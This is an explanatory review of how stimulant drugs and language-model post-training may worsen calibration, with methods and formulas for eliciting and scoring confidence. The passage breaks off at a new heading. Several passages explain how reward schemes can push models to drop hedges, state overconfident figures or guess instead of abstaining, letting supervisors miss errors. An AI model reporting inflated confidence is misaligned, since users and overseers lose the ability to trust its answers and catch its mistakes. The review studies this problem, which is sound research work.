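# Do capability-boosting interventions degrade calibration in humans and language models?

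## What calibration is and why better performance might damage it

Calibration is how closely a person's or machine's confidence in its answers matches how often those answers are right. Someone who is 70% sure of each of a hundred answers is well calibrated if about seventy of them are correct. The same test applies to a language model when its answers come with probabilities. People can be well calibrated. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from American forecasting programmes that weather forecasters can give reliable probabilities for rain and temperature.

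Since the 1990s, researchers have reported cases where interventions that improve performance, or should, also seem to make people or models worse at judging when they are right. These interventions range from stimulant drugs to the later stages of language-model training.

### Confidence, accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Suppose three students take the same 100-question exam, and beside each answer they write their confidence, which is their estimate of the probability that the answer is right. All three get 70 answers right, so they have the same accuracy.

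Anna writes 70% beside every answer, and 70% of her answers are right. She is perfectly calibrated, but her percentages are useless for finding her mistakes. Ben writes 90% beside fifty answers, of which 45 are right, and 50% beside another fifty, of which 25 are right. He is also perfectly calibrated, and his percentages help to tell his right answers from his wrong ones, an ability called discrimination. Clara sorts her answers as Ben does, but writes 100% where he writes 90% and 60% where he writes 50%. Her discrimination is as good as Ben's, but she is overconfident by ten percentage points, because her average confidence is 80% and her accuracy is 70%.

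One measure of discrimination is how often a randomly chosen right answer has a higher percentage than a randomly chosen wrong answer, counting ties as half. This is 50% for Anna, which is no better than chance, and 74% for both Ben and Clara.

If the students can then recheck every answer they marked below 60%, Ben rechecks fifty answers, including 25 of his 30 mistakes. Clara and Anna recheck nothing. Clara could fix this by subtracting ten points from every percentage, but no such adjustment would help Anna, because her percentages don't distinguish her right answers from her wrong ones.

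The terms in this literature are easy to confuse. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, separate a subject's general level of confidence from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and warn that researchers often conflate the two. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses the word "calibration" for what this report calls discrimination. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) also mix up calibration and discrimination in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. They imagine two models that are both right 90% of the time, and credit calibration with flagging the better one's errors. But under their own formal definition, such a model could attach 90% confidence to every answer and be perfectly calibrated without flagging any errors, because flagging errors requires discrimination.

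### Why it matters in practice

Decisions about when to check, defer or abstain depend on confidence. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) reports that developers use a language model's confidence to decide whether it should answer a question (abstention), which system should handle the question (routing) and whether to pass it upwards, for instance to a person (escalation). Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that when several models work in a chain, one model's overconfident mistake goes straight into the next model's work.

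When a model's discrimination is weak, withholding its doubtful answers also discards many correct ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. Its confidence is well calibrated, and its discrimination, 71% on the measure above, is in line with published findings. To reduce the error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the operator has to discard 52% of the correct ones. Discrimination can also vary widely by subject. The *Atlas* tested 33 leading models on 1,500 multiple-choice questions, and one of them scored 71% for discrimination overall, but 89% on applied subjects and just under 50% on natural science. Its confidence was therefore no better than chance for deciding which science answers to check.

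People face similar risks from poor calibration, sometimes including physical harm. *Effects of modafinil on simulator driving and self-assessment of driving*, a trial in sleep-deprived volunteers, found that the wakefulness drug modafinil somewhat improved driving and warned that it may induce overconfidence. Tired drivers decide whether to pull over based on how fit to drive they feel, and the drug may change that feeling.

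### What a stimulant is

Stimulants are drugs that raise alertness, attention and energy, many of them by acting on the brain's dopamine pathways. Doctors prescribe them mainly for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and narcolepsy, which causes uncontrollable episodes of deep sleep. Common stimulants include dextroamphetamine, the amphetamine combination Adderall, and methylphenidate, best known as Ritalin (US National Institute on Drug Abuse, *Prescription Stimulants*, 2018). American prescriptions nearly doubled between 2011 and 2022, according to the FDA's *Prescription Stimulant Medications*. Healthy people also take these drugs to perform better. *Enhancement stimulants* (Ilieva and Farah, 2013) describes wide use as study aids among college students in the United States and Canada. Doctors prescribe modafinil for sleepiness caused by disorders such as narcolepsy. Some military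 pilots, including those in the American, Indian, Singaporean and Dutch forces, may also legally receive it when they are short of sleep and must continue a mission (Van Cutsem, Van Puyvelde and colleagues, *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil's effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation*, 2025).

### How a language model is made

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Developers first train it on trillions of tokens to predict the next one, which produces a base model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how a base model and a model with further training continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling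 law and plant breeders' rights, as a page scraped from the web might. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped.

That further training usually has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, developers push it towards answers that people prefer or that a model of people's judgements rates higher. Lambert thinks this stage mostly changes style, with a smaller gain in capability. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a program marks each attempt, for example by comparing a final number with the known solution, and training reinforces whatever led to a correct result. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence for a model from the Allen Institute for AI. Producing the 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days, 47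 for the base model and nine for everything after it, and its makers saw improvements at each of the later stages.

The training objective changes between stages, and this matters for calibration. A base model does best in training when the probabilities it assigns match how often each continuation occurs, so the task rewards a kind of calibration. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines supervised fine-tuning as training with the same next-token objective on a collection of prompts and model answers. Preference training and reinforcement learning instead score whole answers, and in their ordinary form they don't score whether the model's probabilities were right.

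### The suspicion in its two forms

For drugs, the worry is that a stimulant might raise people's opinion of their performance more than it improves the performance itself. *Objective and Subjective Cognitive Enhancing Effects of Mixed Amphetamine Salts*, a placebo-controlled trial in healthy young adults, found no general improvement on 13 measures of cognitive ability, but participants believed the active capsule had helped them more than the placebo. Baranski and Pigeau (1997) had already reported that modafinil led people to overestimate their performance.

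Performance and calibration could plausibly diverge if a drug makes work feel more successful than it is. Ilieva and Farah asked 40 undergraduates who had used stimulants for studying to rate how much the drugs helped with 14 mental functions, on a scale where 4 meant no effect and 7 meant extremely helpful. Attention scored highest at 6.3, followed closely by energy, motivation and alertness, with memory and intelligence well below. These are users' impressions, and the survey did not test performance, but they fit a drug that makes work feel better. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, measured performance on a puzzle in which people pack the most valuable set of items into a limited space. On methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine or modafinil, participants spent more time and took more steps than on placebo, but ended with less valuable selections. People who take effort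 as a sign of success might therefore become overconfident, though this is conjecture. Believing that a pill helped is also different from being too sure of particular answers. A student can think the whole exam went better than it did and still have a reasonable level of confidence in each answer.

For language models, the worry is that training rewards sounding right, or being right, without rewarding knowledge of when one is wrong. Rewarding models for sounding right, as preference training can do, would actively push them towards overconfidence. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) notes that people tend to mark down answers that express uncertainty. A model that learns from their choices may therefore learn to drop its hedges whether or not it has become more accurate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises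 the possibility that reward models, the programs that stand in for human judges during training, also tend to favour confident responses.

Rewarding correct answers puts a subtler pressure on calibration. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with a 20% chance of being right is worth 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth nothing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, who take the argument from Kalai and colleagues, conclude that such scoring makes blind guessing strictly better than abstaining. This explains why a model might stop admitting ignorance. It doesn't by itself explain why a model would state 90% confidence in a guess when asked for a number, because the reward doesn't depend on that number. Calibration may drift if the reward ignores it, but the drift could be in either direction.

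### Some, most or must

People who hold that better performance damages calibration may mean any of three things, and the evidence they need differs a great deal.

A few sound comparisons are enough to establish the modest claim that *some* boosts harm calibration. In each comparison, the questions must be equally hard before and after the boost, the researchers must collect confidence the same way both times, and the match between confidence and accuracy must get worse. A drug study also needs a placebo. The usual example among language models is GPT-4, whose calibration got worse after training on human feedback.

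Testing the claim that *most* capability boosts harm calibration requires a sample of interventions chosen without regard to their results. Striking failures are easier to publish than uneventful successes, so a collection of papers reporting damage isn't such a sample. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense come close to this claim when they write that post-training (everything after the base model) degrades calibration and that standard methods will continue to do so until someone measures it. Their position paper contains no new experiments, and it cites only OpenAI's report on GPT-4 for its central statement, that fine-tuning and human feedback hurt calibration even as accuracy improves. They also give the best reason to doubt that anyone knows how often boosts harm calibration. They looked through the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini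 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of capability scores but no calibration results, so the models people use most are largely missing from the sample.

Finally, someone may hold that a gain in capability must worsen calibration. No number of bad cases can prove this. It needs an argument that the harm is unavoidable, and one clear counterexample would refute it. The claim looks doubtful from the outset, because a subject who was always right and always certain would be perfectly calibrated, so the definitions don't force a trade-off. Steyvers and Peters report, from the studies they review, that larger models tend to be both better calibrated and better at discrimination than smaller ones, and that suitable training can improve people's calibration. A weaker claim is more defensible, namely that gains in capability harm calibration unless the intervention also rewards calibration. But that is a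 claim about current practice, and testing it requires counting how often the harm occurs.

### Limits of the comparison between drugs and training

A drug's effects wear off, whereas training permanently changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Modafinil has a half-life of 9 to 14 hours, so Van Cutsem and colleagues, who tested eleven student pilots on the drug and on placebo, left ten days between the two sessions for it to clear. Model experiments are cleaner in one respect, because the earlier version survives as a file. Ettinger and colleagues released their model from every stage of training, so anyone can put identical questions to it before and after a stage, with no practice effect or memory of the first test. Drug studies also need a placebo to control for people's expectations, which language model experiments do not. Van Cutsem and colleagues told their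 pilots that they would get modafinil in one session and slow-release caffeine in the other, when the "caffeine" was a placebo, so that they would hope for a benefit both times.

Confidence may be a different kind of thing in humans and language models. On the usual account, human confidence comes from reassessing one's own reasoning, and Steyvers and Peters doubt that language models make such a separate assessment unless a prompt asks for one. A model's confidence can also be measured in two ways, by the probability its output layer gives to an answer and by the confidence it expresses in words, while a person's is measured mainly in one. Either measure can be well calibrated when the other is not, so training may damage only one of them.

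The same score can also have different causes. Fifteen points of overconfidence might come from elevated mood in a student on amphetamine or from a chatbot's learned habit of firm phrasing. Fleming and Lau note that even their recommended measure of discrimination cannot distinguish noisier evidence from a standard for feeling "sure" that varies between questions. Discrimination scores also tend to be higher on easier tasks, so an intervention that raises accuracy can change the score without changing self-knowledge. Similar numbers from a drug trial and a training run are therefore weak evidence of a common mechanism, and a remedy that works for one may not work for the other.

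## Collecting confidence and scoring it

Scoring calibration requires a confidence and a mark of right or wrong for every answer. Confidence is harder to obtain. People and language models will both give a number on request, but the number depends on how the researcher asks. Changing the method of collecting a model's confidence can make good calibration look bad even when the model's answers stay the same.

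### Asking people

Researchers usually ask for a confidence rating straight after each answer. Many laboratory studies use a short scale, such as 1 to 4. Fleming and Lau point out that a "4" means little outside the experiment, whereas anyone can compare ratings of 70% with how often those answers were right. A 1-to-4 scale can therefore show discrimination but not calibration. If a drug raised the average rating from 2.8 to 3.2, confidence would have gone up, but nobody could tell whether it was too high. In a task with two options, a percentage scale should start at 50%, because someone who thinks an answer is only 30% likely to be right ought to switch to the other one.

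Some studies instead collect confidence before the answer, for example by asking people how likely they are to remember a word later. Hoven, Lebreton and colleagues (2019), in *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry*, warn that judgements made before and after answering draw on different mental resources, so researchers shouldn't treat them as interchangeable. A person can tell whether an answer came easily only after giving it.

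A quicker method is to ask one question about the whole score, such as "How many of the 40 did you get right?" This doesn't interrupt the task and is enough to measure overconfidence, but it can't measure discrimination because it doesn't record confidence in each answer. Fleming and Lau add that a gap between the estimate and the score is ambiguous, because it might come from a reluctance to rate oneself poorly or from an inability to notice mistakes.

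General questionnaires about self-knowledge are even worse. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* compared people's ratings of how well they monitor their own thinking with the confidence they gave answer by answer. On a test of abstract reasoning, people who rated their monitoring more highly tended to be worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The questionnaire ratings were unrelated to other measures of the same ability, so they probably don't measure it, even inversely.

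Money gives people a reason to report what they believe, but only under the right payment rule. Suppose a participant thinks an answer has a 70% chance of being right. One simple rule pays the stated confidence in dollars for a right answer (70 cents for 70%) and the remainder for a wrong one (30 cents). Under this rule an honest 70% earns 58 cents on average, while a claim of 100% earns 70 cents, so exaggeration pays. A better rule starts from one dollar and deducts the squared difference between the stated confidence $c$ and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the participant believes the chance is $p$, the average deduction is

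$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2=(c-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

Only the first term depends on what the participant reports, and it is smallest when $c=p$. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Developers can also use such rules as rewards in training.

The argument assumes that people care only about their average winnings. Someone who dislikes risk will move their report towards the middle, or place a smaller bet, without being any less sure. This matters for stimulants because a drug that made people bolder with money would raise their bets even if it didn't change their confidence. Researchers can largely avoid this problem by offering a choice between a prize if the answer is right and the same prize with a stated chance, say 75%. The person's confidence is the stated chance at which they find the two options equally attractive. Attitudes to risk have little effect on this choice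 because the prize is the same either way. Researchers paid people for accurate self-appraisal as early as 1967, in an amphetamine trial described in the section on stimulant drugs.

### Reading a model's confidence

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is token probability. On a multiple-choice question, this is the probability the model gives to the letter of the option it chose. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that Anthropic's largest models of the time were well calibrated by this measure on a wide range of questions, provided the prompt listed the lettered options. Without the list, the probability is split among different wordings of the same answer, so "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" may each get a low probability even though the model gives almost none to any other person.

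For an answer of several tokens, researchers can multiply the token probabilities, but this makes long answers look doubtful just because they are long. Most studies therefore take the geometric mean instead. Four tokens at 0.9 each multiply to 0.66, but their geometric mean is 0.9. Both methods measure how probable the words are after a particular prompt, which is related to the probability that the answer is true but not the same as it.

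Stated confidence can be collected without access to the model's internals, and it is what users see. However, models use very little of the scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a whole number from 0 to 100 on knowledge, mathematics and common-misconception questions. Each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on only 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and was right 85% of the time when it did. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the models' numbers stayed clustered near the top, which suggests that the preference for certain numbers is partly a verbal habit. The numbers still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, with discrimination ranging from 0.74 to 0.88. Small models can be much worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency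 into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

A third method combines the first two. The researcher shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the token probability of "true". Kadavath and colleagues call this P(True). It avoids the problem of competing wordings because it measures the probability of a judgement about the answer. However, models tend to rate their own answers as plausible. Kadavath and colleagues got better results when they first showed the model several of its own attempts at the question, and calibration also improved when the prompt included worked examples. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer, but those predictions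 were poorly calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of question.

The last common method is agreement among repeated samples. The researcher asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its output, and takes the share of samples that give the most common answer as its confidence. If seven out of ten samples agree, confidence is 70%. The method can handle answers that are worded differently if someone groups those that mean the same thing. However, a model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it in every sample and get a confidence of 100%. The share also depends on how much randomness the researcher allows, and ten samples can only give confidence in steps of ten percentage points.

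The name of a confidence measure doesn't reliably show how it was calculated. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports a score from repeated samples, but it averages the confidence stated in the samples that gave the winning answer. If seven of ten samples gave that answer and each stated 95%, the score would be 95%, not 70%. The same paper's "token probability" is an average of the confidence figures the model might write, weighted by the probabilities of their digits. If a model puts 60% on writing a figure in the 0.90s and 40% on one in the 0.50s, its "token probability" is 0.79, although it would most likely write a figure above 0.90.

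### Why two methods can lead to opposite conclusions

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known comparison of stated confidence with models' own probabilities, though it is now mostly of historical interest. It tested chat models trained on human feedback (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2) on trivia, school science and common misconceptions. For the GPT models, stated confidence was better calibrated than the models' own probabilities. Using stated confidence lowered GPT-4's ECE from 0.078 to 0.024 on trivia and from 0.219 to 0.201 on science, but it raised Claude 1's ECE on science from 0.216 to 0.265.

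Most of the companies concerned did not release token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated them by drawing ten samples and counting how many agreed. They therefore compared stated confidence with agreement among samples, though readers often take the result to mean that stated confidence beats token probability.

The result also varied a good deal with the wording. On the science questions, GPT-3.5's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.234 when the model gave one guess and its probability together. Asking for the probability in a second message raised the ECE to 0.340, while asking for four guesses with a probability for each, and scoring the most likely one, lowered it to 0.065. This range is wider than the differences between the methods themselves. Some of the variation may come from the answers, which can also change with the prompt.

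Later comparisons disagreed. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026), one found token probability better for less common questions, and another found agreement better than stated confidence. Kim and Kang ran an experiment that helps explain the conflict. Across 20 combinations of five open models and four question sets, they kept each model's answer, stated confidence and mark fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability. The answer followed either the question alone or the prompt that had originally produced it, which asked for a guess and a probability.

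For the same answers, the average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt. Its discrimination also differed, with a type-2 AUROC of 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the original prompt. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, so it looks clearly better than token probability read after the bare question, but worse than token probability read after the original prompt. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the prompt changed which measure was better in this way, by a margin larger than sampling error.

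Most of these were small models giving short answers, though the shift also appeared in four larger ones, with up to 72 billion parameters. If a team measures a base model's confidence after a bare question and a chat model's confidence after a detailed instruction, the difference may come from the prompts rather than the training. Chat formatting can itself change a model's confidence, as discussed in the section on preference training.

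Stated confidence has a similar problem. When Kim and Kang supplied an answer and asked the models only for a probability, correct answers got just 5.6 points more than another model's wrong answer to the same question. Replacing a correct answer with another accepted name or spelling moved confidence by 11 points. Irrelevant answers averaged only 18%, so the answer did affect confidence. Still, stated confidence may reflect how easy the question looks more than it reflects the particular answer.

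Marking errors can also distort results. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) first marked four models' trivia answers using a program that checked them against a list of accepted answers. The program missed correct answers inside longer sentences, and some models wrote longer sentences than others. A comparison with human marking showed that it had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. Cacioli had reported that the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence was. After correction, one model's accuracy rose by 13 points, and the pattern weakened on one set of questions and vanished on the other. Training often changes the length of a model's answers, so a before-and-after comparison could easily contain the same error.

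### The formulas

Number the answers from 1 to $N$. Answer $i$ has confidence $c_i$, between 0 and 1, and a mark $z_i$, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Overconfidence is the simplest score:

$$\text{overconfidence}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}z_i$$

A negative value means underconfidence. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so someone who is far too sure on hard questions and far too unsure on easy ones may score zero despite being poorly calibrated on both.

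Expected calibration error, or ECE, deals with that by sorting answers into groups, called bins, with similar confidence. If bin $k$ holds $n_k$ answers, with average confidence $\bar c_k$ and accuracy $a_k$, then

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{N}\,\lvert a_k-\bar c_k\rvert$$

ECE averages the absolute differences between confidence and accuracy, so it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. In Kim and Kang's experiment, token probability had an average ECE of 0.31 in both conditions, even though it was generally too low after the bare question and too high after the original prompt. Anyone reporting ECE should therefore also report overconfidence.

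ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a subject gives 60% to fifty answers, of which 40 are right, and 80% to another fifty, of which 30 are right, so it is less accurate when it is more confident. With separate bins, ECE is 0.20. With a single bin from 50% to 100%, average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, and ECE is zero. Some researchers use bins of equal width, while others, including Kadavath and colleagues, put the same number of answers in each. Equal-width bins work poorly when a model gives the same few numbers nearly every time, because one or two bins then hold almost all the answers. In practice, the choice of bins may matter less than the prompt. When Kim and Kang tried other ways of computing ECE, the gap between stated confidence and token probability changed by at most 0.027 on average, compared with 0.287 for the change of prompt.

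Small samples inflate ECE. Even a perfectly calibrated subject won't always get exactly seven out of ten answers right at 70% confidence, and because ECE uses absolute values, these chance deviations add to the score instead of cancelling out. With 100 answers spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated subject would have an ECE of about 0.10 on average. With 10,000 answers, it would be about 0.01. Using more bins inflates ECE further because each bin holds fewer answers. An ECE of 0.08 is therefore unremarkable for a person who answered 100 questions, but it indicates real miscalibration in a model that answered 10,000.

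Finally, ECE does not measure discrimination, so Anna in the exam example would get a perfect score of zero. Cacioli compares two models. The first, like Anna, always reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. The second is right 80% of the time and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. The second model has a worse ECE, 0.16, even though its confidence identifies every mistake.

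The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-z_i)^2$$

The Brier score is the same quantity as the deduction in the better payment rule above, so it too is lowest when confidence equals the true chance of being right. Cacioli's two models score 0.090 and 0.074, so the second does better despite its lower accuracy. Always stating 50% confidence gives a score of 0.25.

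If all the answers in each group have the same confidence $c_k$, and overall accuracy is $\bar a$, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(c_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(a_k-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is a squared version of calibration error, so a lower value is better despite the name. Resolution measures how far accuracy differs between the groups, and a higher value is better. Uncertainty depends only on accuracy. It peaks at 0.25, when half the answers are right, and falls to zero when all or none are. A subject can therefore improve its Brier score by becoming more accurate, without getting any better at telling which of its answers are right.

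Type-2 AUROC is the measure of discrimination from the exam example. ("Type 1" refers to the task itself and "type 2" to judging one's own answers.) With $R$ right answers and $W$ wrong ones, there are $R\times W$ ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{\text{pairs where the right answer has higher confidence}+\tfrac12\,\text{ties}}{R\times W}$$

The name comes from a graph. For each confidence level, the researcher finds the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers at or above that level, then plots the first share against the second. The points form a curve, and the area under it equals the fraction described above.

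AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so good discrimination can go with very poor calibration. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the example of someone who reports 100% confidence on every right answer and 99% on every wrong one, and so gets a perfect AUROC of 1.

In theory, a general tendency to be more or less sure doesn't affect type-2 AUROC. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested this on real confidence data, for AUROC and 16 other measures. Recoding people's ratings so that they leaned higher raised their AUROC by about half a standard deviation, probably because rating scales are coarse and a general shift changes which answers are tied.

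### Taking account of skill at the task

A larger problem is the one noted earlier, that discrimination scores tend to rise when the task gets easier. Psychologists developed a measure called meta-d′ (pronounced "meta-d-prime") to deal with it. The starting point is d′, which measures skill at a task with two options, such as saying whether a sentence has had a word removed. The model behind it assumes that each trial gives the subject a single quantity of evidence, which varies from trial to trial along a bell curve. There is one curve for each kind of trial, and d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. Researchers calculate it as

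$$d'=z(\text{hit rate})-z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

In the example, the hit rate is how often the subject says "removed" when a word is missing, and the false-alarm rate is how often they say it when no word is missing. The function $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations. For someone who doesn't favour either option, 69% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 1, and 84% to about 2.

In this model, an ideal observer's confidence depends only on how far the evidence lies from the dividing line between the two options. The observer's d′ then determines how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. With a d′ of zero, right answers are due to chance, so confidence can't separate them from wrong ones. The ideal observer's type-2 AUROC is about 0.66 with a d′ of 1 and about 0.80 with a d′ of 2. The observer uses the evidence perfectly in both cases, so the difference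 in AUROC comes entirely from skill at the task.

Meta-d′ runs this calculation backwards. The researcher takes the discrimination a subject actually showed and finds the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce it. Dividing by the subject's real d′ gives the ratio

$$M\text{-ratio}=\frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 0.7 to mean that 30% of the evidence behind a subject's decisions is lost when the subject judges their confidence. Rahnev is more cautious, because mixing questions of different difficulty can also raise or lower the ratio. In Rahnev's data, making a task easier raised type-2 AUROC by an average of 2.3 standard deviations, while the M-ratio fell by only 0.18. The M-ratio is therefore far closer to being independent of skill than type-2 AUROC, though not fully independent.

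Servajean and Servajean applied the method to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium. In one task, the models had to say whether a "the" had been deleted from a sentence. GPT-5 was better at the task, with a d′ more than twice that of either of the other two models. Its M-ratio was also higher, but the difference was too uncertain to show that it was better at judging its own answers.

The measure has two serious limits. The first is that it needs many answers. Rahnev split each person's answers in half, scored each half and compared the results. The two scores correlated at only 0.42 on average with samples of 50 trials, and at 0.86 with 100. Scores from different days agreed much less well, even with 400 trials, whereas average confidence was very stable. Rahnev recommends at least 100 answers per person for comparisons within people and 400 for comparisons between them. A short drug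 trial is much more likely to detect a change in average confidence than a change in discrimination, so if it finds no effect on discrimination, that is weak evidence that there is none.

The other limit is that meta-d′ needs a task with two options. An open question such as "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" has no hit rate or false-alarm rate in the required sense. Some researchers have calculated a "d′" anyway, from the same table of confidence against correctness that supplies meta-d′. Cacioli, who did this in an early version of the trivia study and later withdrew it, explains that the ratio of the two then stays close to 1 whatever the subject's self-knowledge, because both come from the same data. The formulas that Dai and Wang print have the same flaw, and two of their three question sets, one of four-option questions and one of mathematics problems, do not meet the two-option requirement.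 Their finding that a 0-to-20 scale gives a better M-ratio than 0 to 100 therefore needs confirmation with another measure.

For open questions, Cacioli uses a substitute from information theory. It is the share of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right that disappears once the confidence is known:

$$\text{meta-}I_{2r}=\frac{I(\text{correctness};\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correctness})}$$

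Here $H$ is the uncertainty about correctness in bits, and $I$ is how much knowing the confidence reduces it. The result is 0 when confidence is unrelated to correctness and 1 when it identifies every mistake. Unlike the M-ratio, this measure doesn't compare the subject with an ideal observer of equal skill.

### A worked example

Suppose a student or a model answers 100 questions before a capability boost and 100 equally hard ones after it.

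- **Before:** 50 answers at 50% confidence, of which 25 are right, and 50 at 70%, of which 35 are right.
- **After:** 50 answers at 70% confidence, of which 30 are right, and 50 at 90%, of which 40 are right.

Accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, while average confidence rises from 60% to 80%. Before the boost, both groups match their confidence exactly, so overconfidence and ECE are zero. Afterwards, the answers at 70% are right 60% of the time and those at 90% are right 80% of the time. Each group is ten points too confident, so overconfidence is 0.10 and

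$$\text{ECE}_{\text{after}}=0.5\times\lvert0.6-0.7\rvert+0.5\times\lvert0.8-0.9\rvert=0.10$$

For the Brier score, a right answer at 70% costs $0.3^2=0.09$ and a wrong one costs $0.7^2=0.49$. At 50%, every answer costs 0.25. At 90%, a right answer costs 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. The totals are

$$\text{Brier}_{\text{before}}=\frac{50(0.25)+35(0.09)+15(0.49)}{100}=0.23$$

$$\text{Brier}_{\text{after}}=\frac{30(0.09)+20(0.49)+40(0.01)+10(0.81)}{100}=0.21$$

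For type-2 AUROC, the 60 right and 40 wrong answers before the boost make 2,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in $35\times25=875$ of them, and $25\times25+35\times15=1{,}150$ are ties. After the boost there are $70\times30=2{,}100$ pairs, with the right answer higher in $40\times20=800$ and $30\times20+40\times10=1{,}000$ ties. So

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{before}}=\frac{875+575}{2400}=0.604\qquad\text{AUROC}_{\text{after}}=\frac{800+500}{2100}=0.619$$

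| Score | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.70 | better |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 0.10 | worse |
| ECE | 0 | 0.10 | worse |
| Brier score | 0.23 | 0.21 | better |
| Reliability (part of Brier) | 0 | 0.01 | worse |
| Resolution (part of Brier) | 0.01 | 0.01 | same |
| Uncertainty (part of Brier) | 0.24 | 0.21 | lower, because accuracy rose |
| Type-2 AUROC | 0.604 | 0.619 | slightly better |

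The Brier score improved even though the subject's calibration got worse. The uncertainty term fell by 0.03 because the subject got more answers right, and this outweighed the 0.01 increase in the reliability term. Subtracting ten points from every confidence after the boost would remove that increase and lower the Brier score to 0.20.

The rise in AUROC is no better evidence of improved self-knowledge. In both tests, the more confident group is right 20 points more often than the less confident one, which is why resolution stays the same. AUROC rises only because 70 right and 30 wrong answers make fewer pairs of one right and one wrong answer than 60 and 40 do. With 100 answers, each AUROC also has a standard error of about 0.05, so a difference of 0.015 could easily be chance.

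The damage to calibration can cause a supervisor to miss mistakes. Suppose the supervisor checks every answer with less than 85% confidence. Before the boost, the supervisor checks all 100 answers and can catch all 40 mistakes. After it, the subject makes fewer mistakes overall, but 50 answers go through unchecked and ten of them are wrong, twice as many as a confidence of 90% implies.

### Which score answers which question

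If people will read the confidence as a probability, for example to decide whether a 90% answer is safe to act on, calibration matters most. ECE measures the typical size of the error, overconfidence gives its direction, and a plot of accuracy against confidence shows the confidence levels at which it occurs. If people will use confidence only to choose which answers to check first, type-2 AUROC is the better measure, because only the order of the answers matters. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call AUROC less useful than calibration for deployed models, but that depends on how the confidence is used. Poor calibration like Clara's is also easier to correct than poor discrimination like Anna's.

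The Brier score combines accuracy, calibration and discrimination in one number. This makes it useful for choosing between two finished systems that will answer the same questions, but a poor test of whether a boost damaged calibration, unless the researcher also reports the three parts separately. The M-ratio can test whether a subject has become better at judging its own answers than its new skill would predict, provided the task has two options and there are at least 100 answers.

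Changes in accuracy can affect ECE too. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, consider a model that attaches the same confidence $q$ to every answer. If its accuracy is $a$, its ECE is $\lvert a-q\rvert$. If the model always reports 90% and its accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, its ECE falls from 0.30 to 0.20, although the way it assigns confidence hasn't changed.

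## Comparing before and after when accuracy also changes

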